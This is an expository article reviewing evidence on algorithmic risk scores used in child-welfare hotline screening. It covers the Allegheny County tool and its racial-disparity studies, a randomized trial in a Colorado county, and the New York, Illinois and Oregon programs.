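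A second result, that the score alone was more accurate than the workers, did not hold after the correction. The researchers had counted an investigation as accurate if the child was later removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a dismissal as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%; in the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. The selective labels problem also remains, because nobody knows what an investigation would have led to when the workers dismissed a call that the score would have sent on.

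To learn why workers departed from the score, the researchers visited the hotline office in July 2021, where they observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. These workers considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post on the study, gives the example of a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant. The ACLU auditors criticised the tool for counting old records like this.

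The interviews are indirect evidence because they took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county had already replaced version 1. Workers also overrode the score in both directions for Black children, not only to be more lenient. Of all Black children in the original data, workers dismissed 22% who would have been investigated based on the score alone, and investigated about 13% who would have been dismissed.

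### Investigations before and after August 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of a kind that workers could dismiss and mostly about neglect. They left out families who already had an open case. A referral counted as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. They then estimated

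$$y_{it} = \beta_0\,\text{Black}_{it} + \beta_1\,\text{Post}_{it} + \beta_2\,(\text{Black}_{it} \times \text{Post}_{it}) + \beta_3 X_{it} + \gamma_m + \gamma_y + \epsilon$$

where $y_{it}$ is 1 if the county investigated referral $i$ in month $t$, and $\text{Post}_{it}$ is 1 if the referral came after the tool's introduction in August 2016. $X_{it}$ covers details such as the allegation, the type of caller and the children's ages. The two $\gamma$ terms absorb differences between years and between months of the year. $\beta_0$ is the gap between Black and white referrals before the tool, and $\beta_2$ is how much the gap changed afterwards.

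The gap was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Some of the original gap came from differences between the referrals. Among referrals with similar details and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1. The researchers computed these scores retrospectively with version 3 of the model.

The gap shrank most among referrals that scored 18 to 20, falling by 6.0 points from 9.2. Most of these referrals come under the high-risk default, so much of the effect may come from that rule rather than from the displayed score. The researchers warn that a tool without such a default may not have the same effect elsewhere.

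The estimate depends on the assumption that investigation rates for Black and white referrals would have moved in parallel without the tool. The researchers saw no consistent trend in the gap before 2016. They also argue that any other explanation would have to account for why the effect differed by score.

They write that they know of no other change in screening that coincided with the tool. However, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists several. Before the tool, staff had to visit every reported household with a child under 7 to decide whether to investigate. Afterwards, the rule covered only children under 4. Screeners, who had mostly gathered information, also began recommending decisions to their supervisors.

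Black referrals tend to include more young children, so the new visiting rule may have affected them more. The regression controls for the children's ages, but not for a change in how age affected screening. Still, it isn't obvious why the rule would matter most at high scores.

The effect may also have faded. In the year-by-year estimates, the overall gap dropped sharply when the county introduced the tool and then widened again, although the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

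### Removals, with abuse referrals as a control

Because investigators do not see the score, the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they investigate. Before the county adopted the tool, Black referrals were 3.7 percentage points more likely than white ones to end in a child's removal within three months. After adoption, this gap fell by 1.9 points.

For removals, the researchers also had a control group, the abuse referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score. If judges had become more reluctant to remove Black children for some unrelated reason, for example, the removal gap should have narrowed after abuse referrals as well. It barely did:

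$$\underbrace{-1.8}_{\text{change in gap, neglect}} - \underbrace{(-0.1)}_{\text{change in gap, abuse}} = -1.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

This reduction is 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap. The county had expunged older abuse records, so this comparison starts in 2015 and uses 55,134 referrals. The result is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval ranges from nearly closing the gap to leaving it unchanged.

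This comparison instead assumes that, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed equally after neglect and abuse referrals. One reason this might not hold is the opioid crisis, which mostly hit white communities. A parent's drug use features in 22% of the neglect referrals but only 4% of the abuse referrals, so the crisis could have raised removals of white children after neglect referrals and narrowed the gap even without the tool. The researchers control for whether a referral mentions drugs, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all.

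### Did the decisions get better?

Gaps can also shrink because an agency makes worse decisions about one group. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at two kinds of apparent mistake. They called a dismissed referral a false negative if a child was removed within six months. They called an investigated referral a false positive if no removal followed in that time or, in a second version, if the investigator substantiated no allegation.

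| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, removal within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

(These are shares of all referrals, so they are not comparable with false positive and false negative rates in the usual sense.)

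All six figures improved. False negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, which suggests that the tool mainly added white families at high risk of removal to the pool of investigations. The drop in false negatives came from referrals with high scores. Investigations that led to no removal became more common among these referrals and less common among those with lower scores. The researchers consider this a worthwhile trade-off, because missing a child in serious danger is probably worse than an unnecessary investigation, and some families get useful services from an investigation even without a removal.

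The first two rows use removal as the measure of whether a child was in danger. The researchers accept that officials sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. This argument supports comparisons over time more than comparisons between racial groups, because Baron and colleagues found that Michigan officials left white children in dangerous homes more often than Black children. If Allegheny officials do the same, some white children whom the hotline wrongly dismissed will not be counted as false negatives.

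False negatives could also have fallen because removals became rarer for other reasons. The tool did not affect the screening of abuse referrals, yet the share followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8% to 4.3% for white referrals and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black ones. Removals within three months of an abuse referral show no such decline, so it is unclear how much removals were falling generally. A general decline would have raised the figures in the second row of the table, but they fell, which makes that improvement more persuasive.

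The researchers also estimated the unwarranted disparity in investigations, measuring risk by whether a child left at home would be removed within six months. Allegheny does not assign calls to screeners at random, so they could calculate only a range. The disparity fell from about 9–10 percentage points to about 6–7, so most of it remained.

### How a score with a wide gap can narrow the workers' gap

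Workers can treat Black and white families more alike by paying attention to a score that rates Black families as riskier. A made-up example shows how. Suppose that 60% of calls about group A and 40% of calls about group B have high scores. Without the tool, screeners investigate 30% of low-scoring calls in both groups, but they investigate 70% of group A's high-scoring calls and only 60% of group B's. Altogether, they investigate 54% of calls about group A and 42% of calls about group B, a gap of 12 points.

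The county then introduces the score, and screeners start investigating 70% of high-scoring calls in group B too. Group B's overall rate rises to 46%, and the gap falls to 8 points. If the county investigated every high-scoring call and no others, the gap would be 20 points.

The score has two opposing effects on the gap. It leads screeners to treat calls with the same score more alike, which narrows the gap. It also shifts investigations towards high-scoring calls, more of which concern group A, and this widens the gap. In Allegheny, the narrowing effect seems to have been at least as large as the widening effect. But this depended on how closely screeners followed the score, and the county could widen the gap by giving them less freedom to depart from it.

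### What screeners did with wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had made database queries return zeros for some inputs, such as parts of a family's history, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to study whether screeners follow a score when it is wrong. They examined 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

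Screeners did not follow the score blindly. They sent 66% of all calls that the software marked as mandatory screen-ins to investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher to investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case or connected the family to an existing one in more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into, compared with 15% of the other calls they looked into in that range.

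The screeners probably didn't notice that the software was broken. They could see the original records, including the history the model was missing, and most had learned the job before the tool existed, so they could have reached the right decision without giving the score much thought. The researchers wonder whether newer workers, trained with the score from the start, would do as well.

Some evidence suggests that the mark mattered less than it appears. For calls that should have been mandatory screen-ins, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, and the researchers attribute this increase to the tool. Yet the rate was about the same whatever score the screen displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. If the mark had caused the increase, calls that wrongly lacked it should have been investigated less often. Perhaps the tool's arrival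 led screeners to read the records more carefully, or perhaps the calls with missing history were unusually worrying in other ways.

The researchers found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. They concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened racial disparities. Among calls that should have been mandatory screen-ins, the investigation rate did not vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood.

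### The county's evaluations

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they examined version 1 by comparing about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, after screeners began using the score, investigations more often led to an opened case or, if no case was opened, were followed by a new referral within two months. This improvement lasted for white children but faded for Black children. Children aged 4 to 6 whose referrals screeners dismissed became slightly more likely to be referred again, probably because of the change in the visiting rule. The evaluators found no sign that the 11 busiest screeners had become more consistent,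 though they could have detected only a large change. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found, among 29 screeners, that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 31% of low-risk referrals but only 61% of mandatory screen-ins.

The evaluation also found that the racial gap in opened cases had narrowed, mostly because more white children had cases opened. The investigators who opened these cases had not seen the score, so they were not simply deferring to it. If the hotline had been overlooking white children who needed protection, as the Michigan results suggest it might have been, opening more of their cases is the right way to close the gap. Critics could still object that this brings more families under the agency's supervision and does little for Black families. The number of opened cases also does not show whether the children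 were better off.

Later results don't fit the objection well. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' unadjusted data from 2015 to 2019, the removal rate fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black children referred for neglect and rose by about half a point for white children. The drop for Black children therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the narrowing in the racial gap.

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covered the later versions. It compared referrals from October 2019 onwards with those from the same period before the tool. Among neglect referrals that the hotline screened in, the chance of a removal within 180 days fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for Black children and from 7.3% to 5.9% for white children. The racial difference was no longer significant. The share of investigated neglect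 referrals that led to an opened case also fell in both groups.

The tool probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because removals also fell by a third after abuse referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince stressed that they could not separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, that the two periods were more than three years apart, and that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the second. Although some racial gaps in later outcomes widened, the two researchers concluded that the tool and the policies around it had "modestly narrowed" racial differences.

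The county's summary is more favorable. A table in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the evaluation found the removal gap had closed completely and the investigation gap had shrunk by 32%, but it marks neither reduction as statistically significant. The gap in opened cases shrank by 92% after neglect referrals, which was significant, and by only 15% after abuse referrals.

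### Can the tool's designers evaluate it fairly?

Two of the 2026 paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, designed the tool. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. This is a reason for caution, because a study like theirs involves many defensible choices about which years to include, what to control for and how long to follow the children, and these choices can affect the results a good deal. The county's summary cites a 2023 version of the paper, in which the tool closed 73% of the removal gap, but the published estimate is 48%.

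Researchers who did not design the tool mostly found changes in the same direction, but smaller or less certain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the racial gap in investigations shrank by only 0.7 points. They used a shorter pre-tool period than Rittenhouse and colleagues did, counted children rather than referrals, and made no adjustments. The Stanford evaluators, whom the county paid, found a reduction in the investigation gap that was not statistically significant. There is fairly good evidence that the tool did not widen racial gaps, but the evidence that it halved the gap in removals is much weaker.

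Evidence from other places is also mixed. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied different tools, which investigators in 121 counties used after a call had passed screening. After agencies adopted the tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children. They confirmed it more often for children with high risk scores, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance.

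## A Colorado county: a randomized trial of giving workers the score

The before-and-after comparisons from Pennsylvania could not fully separate the score's effects from those of other changes at the time. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by randomizing which families' scores workers could see. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name, and their analysis covers 4,681 children. The county is 92% white and somewhat richer than the national average.

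### How the trial worked

Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to review new referrals. Someone reads out the caller's allegation, others look up the family's history, and the team talks until everyone agrees on whether to investigate. During the trial, one worker also looked the family up in a separate computer program after the allegation was read out. The program showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child if the family was in the intervention group, with the highest score displayed most prominently. It showed no score for families in the control group.

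The score ranks children by their estimated chance of removal within two years. This chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's designers, led the team that built the model, again using LASSO. It relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection agencies and leaves out race, disability and the current allegation. No score required an investigation or set a default decision. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require it. According to their notes, teams checked it for at least 73% of the children who had a score.

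Grimon and Mills randomized households rather than referrals, so a family reported again normally stayed in its original group. Three programming errors affected the assignment. The first overwrote the original assignment of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. The second moved another 80 children from the control group to the intervention group partway through the trial. The third made some large groups of siblings more likely to get a score, and the analysis adjusts for this. The two groups had similar histories before the trial, and the main results change little when the 80 children who switched are handled differently in the analysis, unless all of them are assumed to have had extreme outcomes.

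Grimon and Mills did not design the tool, but the team that designed it ran the randomization. Their study is part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

### Hospital records as a measure of harm

An agency's own records are a poor way to evaluate its tool, because the score can influence what they contain. If workers dismiss a call because of a low score, nobody looks for maltreatment and the records show none. Hospital records avoid this problem, since a doctor who treats a broken arm has not seen the score. Grimon and Mills used them to test whether giving workers a score prevented injuries. The Allegheny designers had used them earlier to check whether their score predicted injuries.

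The researchers counted six kinds of visit to hospitals anywhere in Colorado: high-priority visits, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented (such as some asthma attacks), visits related to drugs or alcohol, injuries from assault or self-harm, and visits that a doctor coded as maltreatment. The last kind is the most direct evidence of abuse, but doctors rarely use the code. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for older problems.

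The researchers then combined the six counts into a harm index. If $x_{ik}$ is child $i$'s number of visits of kind $k$, and $\bar{x}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the control group, the index is based on

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

which they rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. Dividing by $s_k$ gives rare kinds of visit as much weight overall as common ones, so a single visit coded as maltreatment raises the index far more than a single high-priority visit.

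Hospital records are also an imperfect measure of abuse and neglect, because most childhood injuries have nothing to do with abuse and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Parents who fear the agency may avoid hospitals, which would make a tool look protective when it is not. This probably didn't happen here, since the total number of hospital visits was almost the same in both groups.

### Fewer injuries, but with wide uncertainty

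The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the intervention group, with a p-value of 0.046. This means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 4.6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not.

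| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per child, control group | Difference with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Coded as maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The 21% reduction amounts to about three fewer injury visits per 100 children. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. None of the six differences is significant on its own. All six are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because one visit can count under several headings.

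The researchers had some freedom in choosing what to report. In 2020 they listed dozens of primary outcomes, including new referrals and removals, in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials. Neither referrals nor removals changed detectably, though the trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals. The researchers specified the hospital measures in more detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital data. They therefore could not have picked the measures that looked best, but they had not specified how they would combine the measures. Other ways of combining them gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

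The estimate has also shrunk. Grimon and Mills (2025), in an earlier version of *Better Together?*, reported a 29% reduction in injuries.

The clearest difference was among children with the most extreme hospital records. About 1.5% of the control group fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample, and access to the score reduced this share by 60% (p = 0.004), or by about 20 children. The researchers had not planned this test. When they recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the reduction in the index was smaller and no longer significant. Much of the overall result seems to come from a few children with many visits. The estimate that the tool paid for itself also seems to depend on these few children. It multiplies 20 children by $62,500 in public costs per maltreated child and compares the result with about $280,000 for two years of the tool.

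### Black children and other groups

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, but they investigated fewer Black children with low scores. Without the score, Black children in the lower half of the risk range were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children in that half. With it, the gap was about 2 points. (These figures come from the paper's regression table. Its text gives the original gap as 60 points.)

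Only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 5 to 75 points. The researchers had planned to use the full 1–20 scale instead of splitting children into two halves by score, and on that scale the reduction was not significant. It was also not significant when they added hospital records of race to the agency's, or when they looked at Black children across all scores. The estimates all suggest a smaller gap, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

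Investigating fewer children is an improvement only if the children left uninvestigated are safe. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in hospital-recorded harm among low-scoring Black children, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed one.

In the control group, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps than for other children. These gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when workers had the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children. An earlier draft of the paper reported a highly significant joint result that was caused by a software error.

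Grimon and Mills argue that the estimates are still informative. Someone who starts out thinking that any change in a gap, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, is equally likely should be mostly persuaded by the data that the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income did not widen. But this starting point treats a complete reversal of a gap as just as likely as a small change. Someone who expected a small effect, which seems reasonable for an optional number on a screen, would learn much less from the data.

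### How could the score have helped?

Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. In both groups, the investigation rate was roughly the same at every score level. This may be partly because the law makes the current allegation decisive, and the score does not take it into account. Many high-scoring families were also already in contact with the agency, and 30% of children with the highest scores had been investigated in the previous year.

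If the score prevented harm, it must have changed which children the teams chose to investigate, for reasons other than a high score. Two comparisons suggest that it did. Among children the teams did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the intervention group than in the control group (significant only at the 10% level), which suggests that the teams got better at recognizing who was safe. Among children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases in the intervention group and 6% in the control group.

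This explanation holds only if investigations do a lot of good. If the whole benefit came from the first decision about each child, a 0.05 reduction across all children would mean an extra benefit of about 0.17 standard deviations for each of the 30% who were investigated. That is more than a third of the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Later decisions may also have contributed, since the average child was referred about twice during the trial and teams could use the score each time.

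Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history, letting workers concentrate on what was new. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 percentage points higher for teams with the score, and the share that used words about time or urgency, such as "new" or "prior", was 4.3 points higher. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The workers may have been judging who would benefit from a visit, which the score does not predict.

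However, the evidence for a change in attention is weak. The researchers chose the word lists with this explanation in mind, and a model trained on the notes predicted which teams had seen a score only slightly better than chance (its AUC was about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for random guessing).

### What the score alone might have done

The trial had no group in which the score made the decisions, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in the control group if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They divided the children into four groups:

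- If the workers and the score would both have investigated a child, the child's actual outcome stands.
- If neither would have, the actual outcome also stands.
- If only the workers investigated, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.
- If only the score would have, they replaced the child's harm index $y_i$ with $\max(y_i - R, \underline{H})$, where $R$ is the assumed benefit of an investigation and $\underline{H}$ is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

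They repeated the calculation for a range of values of $R$. For values below one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, children did better in the trial's intervention group than under the score alone, but the difference was not significant. The third assumption favors the score, since some of the children whom only the workers investigated presumably needed investigating. The fourth could err in either direction because it treats every child as benefiting equally. For example, a high-scoring child whom the agency investigated last month may gain little from another visit.

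A second analysis examined whether the county should have required investigations for children at the top of the scale. In the control group, children who scored 20 but whose cases the teams dismissed had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. In the intervention group, the index was 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the reduction). A mandatory rule might therefore have helped workers who lacked the score, but it would have added less for those who had it.

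Following the score alone would also have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers ordered without it. This estimate depends only on the rule and the 30% limit, not on any assumption about the benefits of investigation. It resembles the Allegheny finding that workers produced smaller racial gaps than the score would have. But Hispanic and low-income children also had more hospital harm in the control group, so some extra investigations could be justified. Grimon and Mills reply that the extra investigations would not have reduced harm more for these children, but this claim again depends on the assumed value of $R$.

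These exercises cover only one score, which was deliberately based on limited information. A model that could use the current allegation might do better on its own, and workers might then have less to add.

### What caseworkers said about a similar score

The notes from Grimon and Mills's trial record only part of what the teams discussed. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses full transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals, from Douglas County, a different Colorado county. The developers of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial built a similar one for Douglas County, which introduced it through its own year-long randomized trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

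Workers in Douglas County welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and found middling ones useless. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events or lacked information about the family's present situation. They dismissed one referral with a score of 19 partly because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Some of their explanations were mistaken, since workers often assumed that the score used parents' criminal records, which it did not.

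Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider whether a child's cuts came from abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led them to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the family. The researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions to investigate.

This fits part of Grimon and Mills's account, since workers in both counties did not simply follow the score and relied on information it lacked. But the transcripts offer little support for the claim that seeing a score improves decisions, because workers in Douglas County mostly discussed recent events to defend a decision they had already made.

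The difference may be due to when teams saw the score. Teams in Douglas County looked at it after reaching an initial decision, so it could not affect the discussion that led to that decision. Teams in the other trial saw it before they deliberated. The transcripts also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and only some of the 207 referrals had a score available. The transcripts therefore don't refute the attention explanation, but nobody has yet observed it directly.

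Results from other counties differ too. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where the software could show scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals, but it had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and the effect faded over time.

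In Northampton County, by contrast, supervisors did act on high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomized evaluation with 4,752 referrals. They found that access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later maltreatment referrals, with no evidence that it widened racial gaps. However, later referrals may have fallen simply because more children were in foster care.

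## New York, Illinois, Oregon and California: tools kept and tools dropped

Randomized trials like those in Colorado and Northampton County are rare. New York City has used a risk score since 2018 without studying its effects. Illinois, Oregon and the state of California dropped their tools, and Los Angeles County dropped one and adopted another. These decisions were based mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

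### New York City's severe-harm model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) scores the families it is investigating by how likely a child is to suffer severe harm. Few people outside the agency knew how the model worked until May 2025, when The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* described an internal audit obtained through a public records request. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) recounts that ACS took nine months to release three heavily redacted documents in response to an earlier request. ACS withheld the algorithm itself, saying that disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety.

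The model uses 279 variables, and ACS trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Washington gives different training years, 2009 to 2017, perhaps for a different version. The variables include the family's history with ACS, earlier injuries, the number and length of hotline calls, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and where the family lives.

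ACS uses the score only after an investigation has opened, to pick 200 or 300 cases a month for extra review. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) reports 60,000 investigations a year, so the reviews cover about 4% to 6% of them. In a review, a senior specialist may tell the investigators to interview more relatives, call teachers, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. A false positive means a more intrusive investigation than the family would otherwise have had. ACS does not tell the family, its lawyer or the caseworker that the model flagged the case.

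The agency's own auditors agreed with much of what its critics say. They wrote that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because ACS investigates some families disproportionately. The model does not use race, but it does use a family's borough, community district and zoning area, and the auditors listed geography as a possible partial proxy for race. They also expected most of the flags to be wrong, because severe harm is very rare.

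Their main finding in the model's favor was that it identified past cases that ended in harm more accurately than the criteria ACS had used before, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol. The comparison is sensible because ACS can review only a few hundred cases a month, however it chooses them. But it doesn't show which families get the extra reviews. A rule that picks infants probably selects families at fairly similar rates across neighborhoods, but a rule that uses the neighborhood itself may not. The Markup reports no racial breakdown of the families flagged by either method.

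Predicting severe harm only partly avoids one weakness of the Allegheny score, which is that it predicts a decision that officials make. Somebody still has to decide whether an injury counts as abuse, and The Markup notes that Black families can face more scrutiny over injuries than white families in similar circumstances. People also report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so the agency probably hears about more of their children's injuries.

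ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman replied that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias. She said the agency combines current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. The last check can miss bias in the histories themselves. If ACS has investigated one family more often than another for the same conduct, their histories differ, so the check does not require similar predictions for them.

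Kaufman also said that ACS had not studied the effects of the extra review, including whether it leads to more removals, and that designing an experiment to do so was not feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because the Colorado county ran an experiment in which it hid scores for randomly chosen families. ACS may not need an experiment anyway. It reviews cases above a certain level of risk, so it could compare families just above the cutoff with families just below it, who should differ little except in the review. Severe harm is probably too rare for this comparison to show whether the review protects children, but several years of cases might show whether it increases removals.

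The agency's purpose in using a model affects how one judges the model's mistakes. In a 2017 report quoted by Abdurahman, Kroll, a consulting firm that monitored ACS for the state, praised the agency's models for directing services to families instead of identifying children for removal. Kroll thought removal models inevitably raised difficult questions about false positives. Abdurahman answers that families who receive services are also monitored. Washington's interviews with 13 Black parents support this objection. One mother said ACS offered her three options within days: preventive services, the same services under court supervision, or removal of her child.

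### Illinois and the children scored at 100%

Beverly Walker, director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services, ended the state's $366,000 risk-scoring program in December 2017 because, she said, it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). None of the reasons she gave involved race. The department had bought the software, Rapid Safety Feedback, from two Florida organizations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. The software searched the department's files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury within two years.

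The program became notorious through figures from the Chicago Tribune, which Miller (2017) reproduces in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*. The program gave more than 4,100 children a probability of death or serious injury of 90% or more, and 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100%. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. Meanwhile, children died with little warning from the software. Semaj Crosby, who was 17 months old, had no high-risk score when searchers found her dead in her home in April 2017, although the department had carried out at least ten abuse investigations there.

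Eckerd Connects defended the model and blamed Illinois's use of it. Eckerd said a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not how likely that outcome was. It also said it had corrected confusing wording on the department's portal. On this account, a score of 100 was a high rank, much like a 20 in Allegheny. Even so, telling a caseworker that a child is certain to be killed or badly hurt is a serious error.

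Eckerd also noted that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analyzed over two years. Those 4,100 cases averaged about 170 a month, fewer than New York reviews. The number of alerts may have mattered less than who received them. Eckerd had recommended that trained specialists handle the scores, as they do in New York, rather than frontline caseworkers.

Eckerd's third defense was that the department had supplied faulty data, which Eckerd said the department had acknowledged. Consistent with this explanation, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. Badly linked records might explain why a child with ten investigations did not get a high score.

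A few missed deaths are weak evidence against a score, because even a useful score will miss many. A better test is how much more often flagged children came to harm than other children. Neither Walker's reported remarks nor Eckerd's reply includes that comparison, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking behind the numbers was useful. Illinois still had good reason to stop showing caseworkers those numbers.

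### Oregon's fairness correction

Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) based its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's score but included race, which Allegheny leaves out. In a November 2019 development document, Oregon DHS argued that leaving race out achieves little because other inputs, such as the number of past reports, act as proxies for it.

Eleven screeners began using the tool in December 2018. By July 2019, about 90% of screeners had completed training and were using it, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The tool drew on more than 180 variables, all from child protection records, and gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One predicted removal within two years if the agency investigated, and the other predicted a future investigation if it did not.

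The designers had reason to think screeners needed help. They scored past reports and found that screeners had investigated 34% of the children with the lowest removal score, of whom about 1% later entered foster care. Screeners had dismissed the reports about a third of the children with the highest score, and 40% of those children entered foster care within two years.

After the model had estimated each child's risk, Oregon applied a fairness correction by using different cutoffs for different racial groups to turn the estimates into the four scores. To use invented numbers, a score of 3 might require an estimated risk of 8% for a child in one group and 12% for a child in another. Oregon used a computer search to look for cutoffs that would bring the groups' error rates closer together while keeping the predictions accurate and staying near the original cutoffs.

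Oregon measured success with a number it called error rate balance. For each pair of groups it divided the smaller false positive rate by the larger, and did the same with the false negative rates. Four groups make six pairs, so this gives twelve ratios:

$$\text{balance} = \min_{g \neq h}\left\{\frac{\min(\text{FPR}_g,\text{FPR}_h)}{\max(\text{FPR}_g,\text{FPR}_h)},\ \frac{\min(\text{FNR}_g,\text{FNR}_h)}{\max(\text{FNR}_g,\text{FNR}_h)}\right\}$$

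A balance of 1 means every group has the same error rates. For the removal score, the correction raised the balance from 0.43 to 0.76 and lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%. The document identifies the groups only by codes, and the names below are the most likely meanings of those codes.

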